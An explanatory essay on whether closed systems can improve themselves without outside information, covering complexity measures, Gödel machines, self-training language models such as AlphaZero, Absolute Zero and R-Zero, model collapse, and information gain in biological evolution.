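The obvious remedy is to count running time as well as length, as Levin's measure Kt does. An object's Kt is the smallest sum of program length and the logarithm of running time among all programs that produce it. Because of the logarithm, 10²⁰ times as much computing adds only about 66 bits. Kt is more useful for organising a search. If a problem's answers are quick to check, trying candidates in order of increasing Kt finds a solution as fast as any algorithm could, up to a constant factor. A short program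 that needs no outside help can therefore be close to optimal in theory, but the constant can be so large that almost all the room for practical improvement lies in reducing it.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Measures that include the limits of the reasoner do better. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of prediction methods that a reasoner is able to use. The set must always let the reasoner ignore the evidence. They then define the V-entropy of an outcome Y, given evidence X, as the lowest average surprise that any method in the set can achieve:

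Hᵥ(Y|X) = the minimum, over methods f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[X](Y).

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that method f gave to the actual outcome after seeing the evidence. (Strictly, the definition uses the greatest lower bound, in case no single method reaches the minimum.) Hᵥ(Y|∅) is the same quantity with no evidence. V-information is the amount by which the evidence helps:

Iᵥ(X→Y) = Hᵥ(Y|∅) − Hᵥ(Y|X).

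For example, let X be two random binary digits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the reasoner can look at only one digit. Given either digit alone, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the V-information is zero, although the mutual information is one bit. If a computer compares the digits and writes the result in the first position, the reasoner can read the answer there. The V-information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

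In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message reveals as much as the plain text to someone with unlimited computing power, but almost nothing to a program that only processes ordinary language until something decrypts it. They describe this gain from decryption as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing makes existing information more usable without creating any, so the inequality still holds for mutual information. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible method.

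V-information requires someone to specify what the reasoner is trying to predict. Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure of how much there is to learn from data in general, and called it epiplexity. Among all the programs that can model the data X within a time limit t, take the program P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The second term is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, Sₜ(X), which measures the structure that a reasoner with that much time can find. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, Hₜ(X), which measures everything that still looks random.

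A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short secret key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If the key has 128 bits and the string has a million, the string's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for a reasoner too slow to find the key. Finzi and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for generators that are secure against fast programs. The computation has created a great deal of apparent information, but all of it is noise, and the epiplexity is close to zero.

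To look for structure as well, they used cellular automata. Each was a row of 64 cells, either on or off, and a fixed rule updated every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 updates from the starting row. The models learned rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, almost at once. The models made no progress on rule 30 because its output looked random to them. They kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computing power, and the measured epiplexity was high. Rule 54 produces moving patterns that collide in regular ways, which a model can learn to recognise. The three rules are equally short, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much a learner can get from its output.

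In another experiment with rule 54, some models had enough computing power to work through the updates one at a time. Past a certain point, those models suddenly did better than the others and the epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned simply to run the rule. Knowledge of the moving patterns is useful to a reasoner that lacks the computing power to run the rule step by step.

Rearranging data can also help. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first made the moves harder to predict but raised the epiplexity. After further training, the board-first models were also much more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

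The proofs are weaker than the experiments. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues proved that epiplexity can grow without limit, but only logarithmically with the size of the data. High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for a particular task. Their results show how closed systems can gain usable knowledge, but not how much they can gain.

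### Gödel machines

A sealed program also needs some way to decide which changes to make to itself. Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The initial program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program itself, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that takes into account both future rewards and the cost of computing.
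2. The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program, called switchprog, together with a proof about it.
3. The proof must establish that running switchprog now gives higher expected utility than leaving the current program alone.
4. The machine then runs switchprog, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine of this kind might start with trial division and find the shortcut for numbers like 10,403. It would adopt the shortcut only after proving that, for the numbers it was likely to factor, the change would save more computation than it took to make.

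If the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search and will make any better rewrite it finds later. A proof that switching now is better is therefore also a proof that waiting is not worthwhile. This keeps the machine from simply taking the first small improvement it finds and getting stuck there, so Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

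The requirement of proof also restricts the machine. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The usefulness of some rewrites will be unprovable in this way, so the machine has to pass over them, as well as any whose proofs would take too long to find. Yampolskiy adds that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so a program cannot easily establish that a successor using the same axioms is trustworthy. The time needed to find proofs is probably the more serious problem in practice, since engineers usually find out whether a change to complicated software helps by trying it.

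Schmidhuber's general design continually receives observations and rewards from its environment, so it does not pass the external-information test. But the design also covers problems that are fully specified at the start, such as factoring one large integer. A Gödel machine could work on such a problem in a sealed computer. It would meet both of Mahoney's conditions, because it would contain the goal function and the verifier and compute each new version of itself from what it already had.

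### Wang's simulation

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) examines how quickly a program could improve in this way, using a simplified model with a fixed set of programs. Each program writes other programs from the set, with fixed probabilities. One program is the target, and the score of every other program is the average number of steps it needs to reach the target. If a new program has a better score than the current one, it replaces it. Otherwise the current program tries again.

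Wang illustrated this with four programs. The first is the target. The second writes the target 75% of the time, so it needs 4/3 steps on average. The third writes the target 25% of the time and the second program another 25%, so it needs 8/3 steps on average. The fourth can never write the target itself, but it writes the second program 58% of the time, so it reaches the target in about 3.06 steps on average. A program can therefore be valuable in this model just because it tends to write programs that are good at producing the target, which is what Yampolskiy meant by getting better at getting better.

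Wang then simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, or just over a million. The starting program was equally likely to write any program in the set, while each of the others wrote only members of a random group of 10 to 100 programs. Picking blindly from n programs would take about n attempts on average. In the simulations, the average number of steps grew roughly in proportion to log n, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. All 100 runs with the largest set reached the target.

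The process was fast because of the score, which Wang calculated in advance by working backwards from the target. This took longer than checking every program in the set would have. The score is like a meter that shows someone in a maze the distance to the exit, but that can't be built without a map of the maze. The calculation required no outside information, because the programs and the target determine all the scores. The simulation therefore supports fast self-improvement only for a system that already has a measure of progress that is good and quick to compute. Wang suggested scoring programs by their performance on design tasks instead, and left open how well the process would work with a noisy or biased score.

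### What a sealed program can and cannot gain

The simplest way a program can improve is by rewriting its own code to do the same work in fewer steps, although an optimiser that only applies a fixed set of techniques soon stops finding improvements. A program can also draw conclusions from what it already has. If it is given the axioms of mathematics, it still has to work out the theorems, and there are infinitely many of them. It can also improve its strategy in any game or task whose rules it already has.

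How much a program can gain without outside input depends on what it starts with. Chen and colleagues report three conditions that Tom Schaul proposed for mastering a capability in a closed system: the feedback must be informative and match the intended goal, the system's experience must be broad enough, and the system must have enough capacity. In a sealed computer, the feedback has to come from a verifier built in from the start. Such a verifier can check chess games, formal proofs and programs with exact specifications, but usually not medical treatments, because whether a treatment works depends on what happens to patients.

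Some problems would remain out of reach in any case. Yudkowsky conceded that a sealed mind should not be able to find Busy Beaver(100), the longest run of any 100-state Turing machine that eventually stops. Chen and colleagues also describe a formal result that internal revision cannot give a system powers that require an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can. Opening the system to the world would not help with these problems unless the world contained an oracle.

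Contingent facts are different because they are learned by observation. The commenter who compared the two versions of AlphaZero gave the example of a flipped coin kept hidden. If a program doesn't know how the coin landed, it can't build a successor that does. With enough computing power, a sealed program could simulate every universe that its physical theories allow, but it would still need information to tell which one it was in.

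Most practical work needs both kinds of knowledge. A sealed program that designs computer chips could find shorter layouts, prove that its circuits were correct and write a better version of its own design software. But neither it nor a successor that ran a thousand times faster could discover that a misaligned machine at the factory was ruining one chip in five, which a technician could find out with a microscope.

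## Do AI systems that train on their own output improve themselves, or only learn?

Mahoney listed machine learning first among the processes that are not RSI. In 2008, most learning programs depended on examples that people had collected. Researchers have since built systems that produce most of their own training data, and a few take in almost nothing from outside once training begins.

### Where outside information enters

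In supervised learning, people give a program examples together with the right answers. Suppose engineers want a program to recognise 1,000 species of bird. They collect a million photographs, and an expert labels each one. The program is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start random. For each photograph, the network assigns a probability to every species. The learning algorithm then computes a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the network's probability for the correct species, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

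A label for one of 1,000 equally likely species carries about 10 bits, so a million labels can carry about 10 million bits, and the photographs carry far more. The network could not have computed this information from its random starting weights. Language models learn the same way, with the next word of the text as the label.

The engineers also choose the network's design, the penalty and the learning algorithm, but they do so before training begins. A system that no longer needs labelled examples may still depend on people for the rules of its task, its verifier or the trained model it starts from.

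### Learning to learn

Yampolskiy did not count genetic algorithms as recursive, because the method that improves the candidates usually stays the same. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, had already described a learning program that can change its own method:

1. The program consists of numbered cells. Each cell has a probability for every possible instruction. These are equal at first, so the program begins by acting at random.
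2. Most instructions do arithmetic, move data or act on the environment, but two of them change the probabilities in the cells. A sequence containing these two can change how the program acts, and also how it will change itself later.
3. The environment occasionally gives a reward. The program keeps a change only while its rate of reward since that change is higher than its rate since each earlier change it has kept. Otherwise it restores the old probabilities.

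For example, suppose the program earns 50 points in its first 1,000 steps, changes itself, and earns 30 points in the next 400. It has earned 0.075 points per step since the change, compared with 0.057 over all 1,400 steps, so it keeps the change for now. Time spent on learning counts too, so the program can also keep a change that helps it find later improvements sooner.

Schmidhuber concluded that a system like this has no explicit difference between learning, learning to learn and other kinds of information processing. If that is right, we cannot separate RSI from machine learning by asking whether a program changes how it learns. Mahoney's criterion still can, because every reward comes from the environment, in which Schmidhuber included any teacher. The program also cannot change one part of itself, the rule that compares rates of reward and reverses changes. The paper's experiments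 were toy problems such as a simple maze. Schmidhuber also admitted that the program can never prove that a change caused the rewards that followed it.

### AlphaZero

In a two-player game, a program can generate its own experience by playing against itself, and the rules determine who has won. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the 1990s, and *SPADE* (2026) traces the method from there to language models. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which dates from 2017, is the clearest example because it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing a single human game. Its training loop had four steps:

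1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. Its weights are random at first, so its judgements are worthless.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead by simulating 800 continuations, concentrating on the moves that the network favours. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays the game to the end, with the network and search choosing the moves for both sides.
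4. Training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the choices made by the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The better network then guides the next search.

The chess version of DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for nine hours on about 44 million games, which it generated using 5,000 specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost 6.

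Before training began, people supplied the rules, the search method, the network's design and various settings. AlphaZero needed no other input, so it meets Mahoney's first condition. It also seems to meet the second, because its software contains the goal of winning and can determine who has won. Mahoney required only that the improver be able to check whether a new version is better, so it doesn't matter that AlphaZero did not test each new network against the old one. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, did run that test, and promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of the games.

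AlphaZero therefore passes the test Mahoney used to exclude machine learning, even though it is a machine-learning program. It is still very different from Good's machine, because its learning algorithm did not change over 44 million games and its skill at chess could not help it design a better algorithm.

### Language models that set their own exercises

A language model usually has no opponent to beat, so its answers must be judged some other way. In most self-training, the model writes several answers to each problem in a set, a verifier checks them, and the model trains on the answers that pass. The improved model then answers more problems.

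Much of this work follows STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions that required common sense. If the final answer matched the answer key, they kept the reasoning as training material. If it did not, they showed the model the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. After several rounds of training, the model scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to give the answers directly. The model produced only the reasoning, while people supplied the questions, the answer key, a few worked examples and the text from which the model had first learned language.

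*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model in two roles, without the questions or the answer key. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice, rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs, and otherwise records the output. As the solver, the model has to predict the output from the program and input, or find an input that produces a given output. In a third kind of task, it sees several inputs and their outputs and has to write the program.

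Python also checks the solver's answers. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, but it is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore gives the proposer a reward of 0.875.

A model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-made problems. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it trained on no human-made mathematics problems. Larger models gained more than smaller ones.

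"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The starting model had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code. Zhao and colleagues found that a model with more training in code gained more from the exercises. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they noted that the model could have started without it.

### Marking by majority vote

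*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the independent verifier too. It uses two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which half the answers match that one. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match.

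This worked at first. A model with 4 billion parameters rose from 42.6 to 49.1 on mathematics benchmarks in three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Two smaller models peaked after one or two rounds. The researchers checked samples of the official answers with GPT-4o, a stronger model, and found that 79% were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. As the questions became harder, the majority was wrong more often, and training rewarded the Solver for repeating its mistakes. *R-Diverse*, a 2026 conference paper, also found that R-Zero's early gains fade, but attributes this to questions that look varied while repeating the same underlying patterns.

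Before the decline, R-Zero did better than Absolute Zero on the mathematics average for all four models compared. A verifier that is often wrong can thus be useful for a few rounds. But agreement among the Solver's answers could not show when training had begun to do harm. The researchers saw the decline because they had benchmarks with known answers.

### The gap between checking and answering

Voting helps because a model's answers together contain more information than any one of them. In R-Zero's first round, the original model answered 48% of the sampled questions correctly, while 79% of the answers chosen by vote were correct. A model can also be better at judging an answer than at producing one, as people often are with crossword clues.

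Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this into a measurement. A model f writes many answers to a set of problems, scores them itself and discards those with low scores. If J(f) is the average accuracy of all the answers and J(f′) is the average accuracy after filtering, then

generation–verification gap = J(f′) − J(f).

Suppose a model gives 100 answers to a problem, and 40 are right. It keeps 50 of the 100, and 30 of those are right. The share of right answers rises from 40% to 60%, so the gap is 20 points.

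If training reproduces the accuracy of the filtered answers to within an error ε, the new model's accuracy is at least J(f) + gap − ε, where J(f) is the original model's accuracy and the gap is the amount by which filtering raises it. The gap is positive if, on every problem, the weight that the model's scores give each answer is positively correlated with correctness. The model therefore needs to judge answers better than chance, but it doesn't need new facts.

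Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models, sampling 128 answers to each problem. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models generally had no positive gap, so they could not improve themselves. Larger models could, but when the researchers repeated the training, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell about as quickly in a model with 72 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion. The researchers suggest that the models settled on wrong answers to some questions and stopped producing the rare right ones.

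The gap also depends on the subject. On trivia questions, it was below one percentage point for every model, presumably because a model that has never learned a fact cannot recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model got 8.8% right at first, and filtering added 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, although checking a sudoku only requires seeing whether a number appears twice. A model can therefore be unable to check answers that are easy to check in theory.

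R-Zero fits this account fairly well. Its verdicts were informative at first, became less accurate as the questions got harder, and stopped producing gains after a few rounds.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, examined what self-training changes inside a model. A model may give a good answer only once in thirty attempts. Asking for many answers every time and picking the best takes a lot of computing power. Self-training does that computing in advance, so that the model gives the good answer at the first attempt. The paper calls this sharpening, and a set of slides on the paper describes it as using computing power to uncover an answer already present in the model.

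In the simplest version of the theory, the model's score for an answer is the probability it assigns to the whole answer. The model may still rarely produce its most probable answer, because probability is spread over an enormous number of possible answers. A sharpened model produces the original model's most probable answer with a probability close to one on nearly every question.

The number of samples that sharpening needs depends on how rare y* is. If the original model gives y* with probability p, it takes about 1/p samples to see it once, which could be 30 for one answer and a million for another. In the theory, coverage is good when the average of 1/p over all questions is low. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that filtering samples and training on the best ones is essentially optimal when coverage is good enough. They also showed that reinforcement learning can do better by exploring,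 because it keeps sampling from the model as it changes and so doesn't need good coverage at the start.

The theorem concerns the answer the model prefers, which might be wrong. When it is, sharpening makes the model give that wrong answer more reliably, much as R-Zero's training did when the majority answer was wrong.

If Absolute Zero mostly sharpens its starting model, the original model should catch up given enough attempts at each problem. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this with versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, counting a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was right. The trained models did better when k was small and the original models did better when k was large, but the second difference was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their own experiments.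 Both results support the sharpening explanation, at least for small models.

Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play cannot produce any solution that the original model gave zero probability. That is true of the training method they analyse, but standard language models give every possible sequence of words some probability, however small. The limit is practical, because training can't reward a correct answer that the model never produces.

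### Starting from random weights

Sharpening needs a model that already knows something, but *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two networks that have random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language. Each program runs for a limited time, and the learner tries to predict its output one byte at a time.

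The researchers reward the generator when training on a program's output would push the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Random output tends to push the weights in unrelated directions, and output the learner has already mastered hardly pushes them at all. The researchers had also considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program that prints random bytes would meet that test and teach the learner nothing.

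They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more computing power for self-play, and much more slowly when they instead drew programs at random from the same language. The generator had found a program for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …) by round 512, while random drawing would take more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner could also work out from a few examples how to do tasks such as reversing a string, without any change to its weights.

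To explain this, Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns into two parts and propose the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ.

L is the prediction error, N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of information about a particular world or set of data, and D_u is the amount of structure common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting. E is the error that would always remain, and the other letters are positive constants. Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, so a learner might discover through self-play that names tend to recur in a text, but not that the capital of France is Paris.

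Natural data never changed the networks' weights, but the researchers did use prediction scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. The networks were also tiny, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Still, sharpening cannot explain improvement that starts from random weights, so self-training can do more than bring out what people have already put into a model.

### Model collapse

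All these systems have some way of favoring certain outputs over others. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues showed what can happen without one by training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. Rare patterns disappeared first, and the later language models produced repetitive nonsense.

Zenil and colleagues give a simple mathematical version of the process. Suppose a model is trained on 100 tosses of a fair coin, 53 of them heads, and estimates that the coin lands heads 53% of the time. The next model is trained on 100 tosses simulated at 53%, and might estimate 49% or 58%. Nothing corrects these errors, and eventually some model will be trained on only heads or only tails, after which every model will predict that same result with certainty.

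The remaining variety can be measured by V, the probability that two tosses differ. V is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0 for one that always lands the same way. If each model learns from N tosses generated by the previous model, V is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. Starting from a fair coin, with 100 tosses per generation, V falls to an average of about 0.18 after 100 generations.

The usual reply is that models collapse because researchers discard the real data at each generation. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided collapse if researchers added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data.

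Zenil and colleagues also calculate how much real data is enough in a simplified model without sampling errors. If real data make up 10% of the mixture in every generation, each generation removes 10% of the remaining discrepancy, and less than 1% is left after 44 generations. The proportion can shrink towards zero and still remove the whole discrepancy, if it does so slowly enough. Proportions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of it, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently. With finite samples, their guarantee also requires sample sizes to grow fast enough that sampling errors become small relative to the correction.

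Collapse is therefore a serious problem for models trained only to imitate their predecessors. It does not rule out self-training with a verifier, although Song and colleagues show that a model can lose variety even when it selects its best answers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* treats collapse as separate from bad judgement, because collapse could affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

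### Which systems pass Mahoney's test?

Even the bird-recognition program meets the first condition if its photographs and labels count as available at the start. The comparison is fairer if each system starts with its code and its weights, random or already trained, but no collection of examples.

| System | No outside information, starting from random weights? | No outside information, starting from the trained model? | Does the system hold the goal and the test? |
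|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber's program | No, because rewards come from the environment | Not applicable | Only the rule for comparing rewards |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Not applicable | Yes |
| Self-play pretraining | Yes, apart from the choice of settings | Not applicable | Yes for its own exercises, but not for natural data |
| STaR | No | No, because people supply questions and answers | No, because people wrote the answer key |
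| Absolute Zero | No | Yes, apart from the optional example | Yes, if Python is part of the system |
| R-Zero | No | Yes | It can check agreement, but not correctness |

Absolute Zero raises the question of whether a verifier such as Python counts as outside information. The same question applies to proof checkers such as Lean, which check whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules. Zenil and colleagues class proof checkers as outside correction because the model's preferences can't affect the result. But they mean outside the model, while Mahoney's first condition concerns what was available at the start.

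A checker that is part of the system from the start therefore adds no external information, however many verdicts it gives. If the checker runs on someone else's computer and the system does not have its rules, its verdicts add information about those rules. If the system already has the rules and uses the other computer only to save time, the checker adds only computing power.

Mahoney's second condition is harder to apply, because it requires the improver to contain the test. Absolute Zero is tested by Python and AlphaZero by the rules of chess, and neither test is part of the system's neural network. Both systems therefore meet the condition only if the improver is the whole system rather than the network alone. If it is the network alone, R-Zero comes closest to meeting the condition, because its model marks its own answers, but that marking became less accurate as R-Zero trained. A fixed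 verifier prevents this decline, but only for tasks that it can check. As Zenil and colleagues point out, an intelligence explosion would involve new kinds of task, so the verifier might have to improve as well.

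## Is biological evolution a kind of self-improvement?

Unlike AlphaZero, whose software includes the rules of chess, a species has no built-in verifier. Whether a mutation is useful depends on the climate, food, predators and diseases the organisms meet, and the only check is whether its carriers leave more offspring. Evolution therefore seems to clearly fail Mahoney's external-information test. But evolution has also changed how evolution works, at least once and perhaps often, while most learning programs never change how they learn.

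### How genomes gain information

Suppose that mice settle on dark volcanic rock. One gene controls the colour of their coats, and its pale and dark variants are equally common at first. Owls catch the pale mice more often, and after enough generations nearly every mouse is dark. A biologist who had never seen the place could now guess the colour of the rock from the mice's DNA. That information entered the genome because owls killed more of the pale mice, without any mouse discovering anything about the rock.

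Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure such information by comparing evolution with and without selection. Let φ(g) be the probability of finding the genotype g if selection plays no part, and ψ(g) the probability if it does. The information is then

D = the sum, over all genotypes g, of ψ(g) × log₂[ψ(g)/φ(g)].

For the mice, φ is ½ for each variant. D is one bit if selection makes the dark variant certain, and 0.53 bits if selection makes it 90% likely. DNA has four letters, so selection that completely determines the letter at n positions adds 2n bits.

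Natural selection depends on differences in fitness. Baez (2017) makes this precise in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, showing that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness, so a population whose members all had the same fitness would learn nothing.

### A simple ceiling

Take a population of N organisms in which a fraction f survives, and suppose that all the survivors are equally likely to become parents. Without selection, any given organism would have a probability of 1/N of being the parent of the next offspring. With selection, that probability is 1/(fN) for a survivor and zero for the rest. The ratio of the two probabilities for a survivor is 1/f, so selection supplies

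log₂(1/f) bits.

In an example from *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, and only two of them can survive and reproduce if the population is to stay the same size. The surviving fraction, f, is then 1/8, and selection supplies three bits of information per generation.

This is a maximum because many deaths have nothing to do with genes. A flood that kills half the mice regardless of colour adds no information. The calculation doesn't need to assume that survivors reproduce equally. If w is an organism's expected number of offspring divided by the population's average, the general formula is the average of w × log₂ w, which cannot exceed log₂ of the largest w in the population. The assumption that one bit of selection among parents can add at most one bit to the genome is much more doubtful.

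The geneticist Motoo Kimura was among the first to treat selection as a way of obtaining information about the environment, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* (2024). In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), Kimura calculated that a population gains L/ln 2 bits per generation, where L is the loss of fitness it bears while better genes replace worse ones. This equals the simple ceiling with f = e^(−L). Kimura put L at 0.199, equivalent to selection removing about 18% of each generation, which gives 0.29 bits.

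At that rate, and with a generation time of about a year, animals would have gained about 10⁸ bits, or only 12.5 megabytes, since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. Kimura's 1961 paper, *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, repeated the estimate and equated this figure with the improved organisation of higher animals over their Cambrian ancestors. The total is rough because the value of L came from a hypothesis about how mutation rates evolve.

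### Sex and weak selection

In a 2003 textbook chapter, "Why Have Sex?", the physicist David MacKay modeled how much faster a population can gain information if its members mix their genes. In his model, a genome has G places, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. With recombination, the shuffling of two parents' genes in their offspring, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation.

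Coin tosses show why. Suppose there are 10,000 places in the genome, and each parent has a random half of them right. The children will average about 5,000 right, typically varying by about 50 either way, like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses. If the better half of the children survive, their average is about 5,040. Shuffling their genes then produces nearly the same spread around the new average, so selection can repeat the gain. Without shuffling, the population soon consists of near-copies of its best members, and further gains depend on rare good mutations.

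The model assumes that each gene contributes to fitness independently of the others. Real genes interact, and recombination can break up a good combination as easily as create one, so √G is probably far too high an estimate for most organisms. On the other hand, *No Speed Limit For Evolution* criticizes MacKay's model for assuming that organisms mate at random, which is not the fastest way to evolve.

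Hledík and colleagues have since proved a general limit that allows for both sex and chance. If C is the average of w × log₂ w, the population gains at most

k × N × C bits per generation,

where k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents. This is larger than the older limits by a factor of about N, the population size. The reason is that producing a generation requires N separate choices of parent, or 2N, and the simple ceiling applies to each choice. A gene with a tiny advantage barely affects any single choice, but it tilts all of them the same way.

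Populations can approach the higher limit only when selection is weak. Suppose one organism in 100 carries a new variant. If only that organism can reproduce, the variant takes over at once. This takes log₂ 100, or 6.6, bits of selection and adds 6.6 bits to the genome. If the variant has only a very slight advantage, the gain is much smaller, but each bit of selection can add as much as 100 bits to the genome. Strong selection is wasteful because it mostly makes the variant spread faster, and only the final result remains in the genome.

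Mutation also destroys information, which limits how much a genome can hold. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* recounts Yudkowsky's argument that mammals could maintain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA, given about one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million letters. Weak selection changes this result too. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a variant that raised fitness by 1%. The population maintained 88 bits while C was only 0.0012 bits per generation, and no single gene held more than about a tenth of a bit.

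For a population of 10,000 sexual organisms and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's figure. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier gains. The estimates differ by a factor of thousands, but in all of them the information comes from differences in survival and reproduction that the environment imposes, so evolution fails Mahoney's first condition regardless of its speed.

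### The level test

Yudkowsky proposed a way to distinguish recursive self-improvement from other kinds of improvement in 2008, in a series of posts written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. Under this proposal, the level test, a process is recursive only if its products change the mechanism that does the improving. A process can take in a great deal of information and still fail the test if it doesn't change how it takes in information.

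Evolution produces organisms through a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. A cat is far more complicated than this cycle, but cats do not alter it. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Yudkowsky called the cycle a protected level because it keeps running in the background while species change. An AI that could rewrite all of its own methods would have no such level.

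To explain why evolution still speeds up at times, Yudkowsky divided its speed into three quantities in *Life’s Story Continues*:

- **Slope** is the quality of the nearby options: how many small changes to the current organisms would be improvements, and how large the improvements are.
- **Resources** are what the search has to work with, chiefly the number of organisms.
- **Efficiency** is how much searching a given amount of resources produces, which depends on how the search works.

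An adaptation can increase evolution's speed and improve its slope without changing its mechanism. If grazing animals evolve a better way to digest grass, the same land supports more of them, and a larger population tries more mutations per generation. Yudkowsky guessed, without working it out, that speed would rise only with the logarithm of the population, so each tenfold increase would add the same amount, until the population was trying every nearby mutation. An adaptation can also improve the slope. The first nerve cells let one end of an animal communicate with the other, which may have made large, mobile bodies possible.

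Yudkowsky accepted that improvements in slope could make evolution accelerate exponentially. For example, an organism with more genes has more places where a useful mutation can occur. Under the level test, therefore, acceleration is not evidence of recursion.

He granted one exception, sex, which he called "the archetypal example of a rare meta-level innovation". Sex evolved, and it changed the cycle by adding recombination. In MacKay's model, recombination means that the same number of organisms, under the same selection, can gain information many times faster.

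Cells and DNA are harder to classify. A cell's boundary keeps a group of genes together, so they share the benefits of their chemical work and succeed or fail as a unit. Yudkowsky first counted the cell as slope, since it opened up a vast range of new organisms and left the cycle much as it was. He then conceded that anyone who counts sex as a change to the mechanism should count cells too, and that the choice was a matter of taste. DNA separated information storage from the chemical work of the cell. It also made copying more accurate, so a lineage could keep more information. When discussing DNA, he remarked that his abstractions were "already breaking down".

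He dismissed the first single-celled eukaryotes, the ancestors of animals and plants, with "Meh, so what". A reader replied that these cells acquired mitochondria, which supply enough energy to run a much larger genome, and that this increased the speed and range of evolution.

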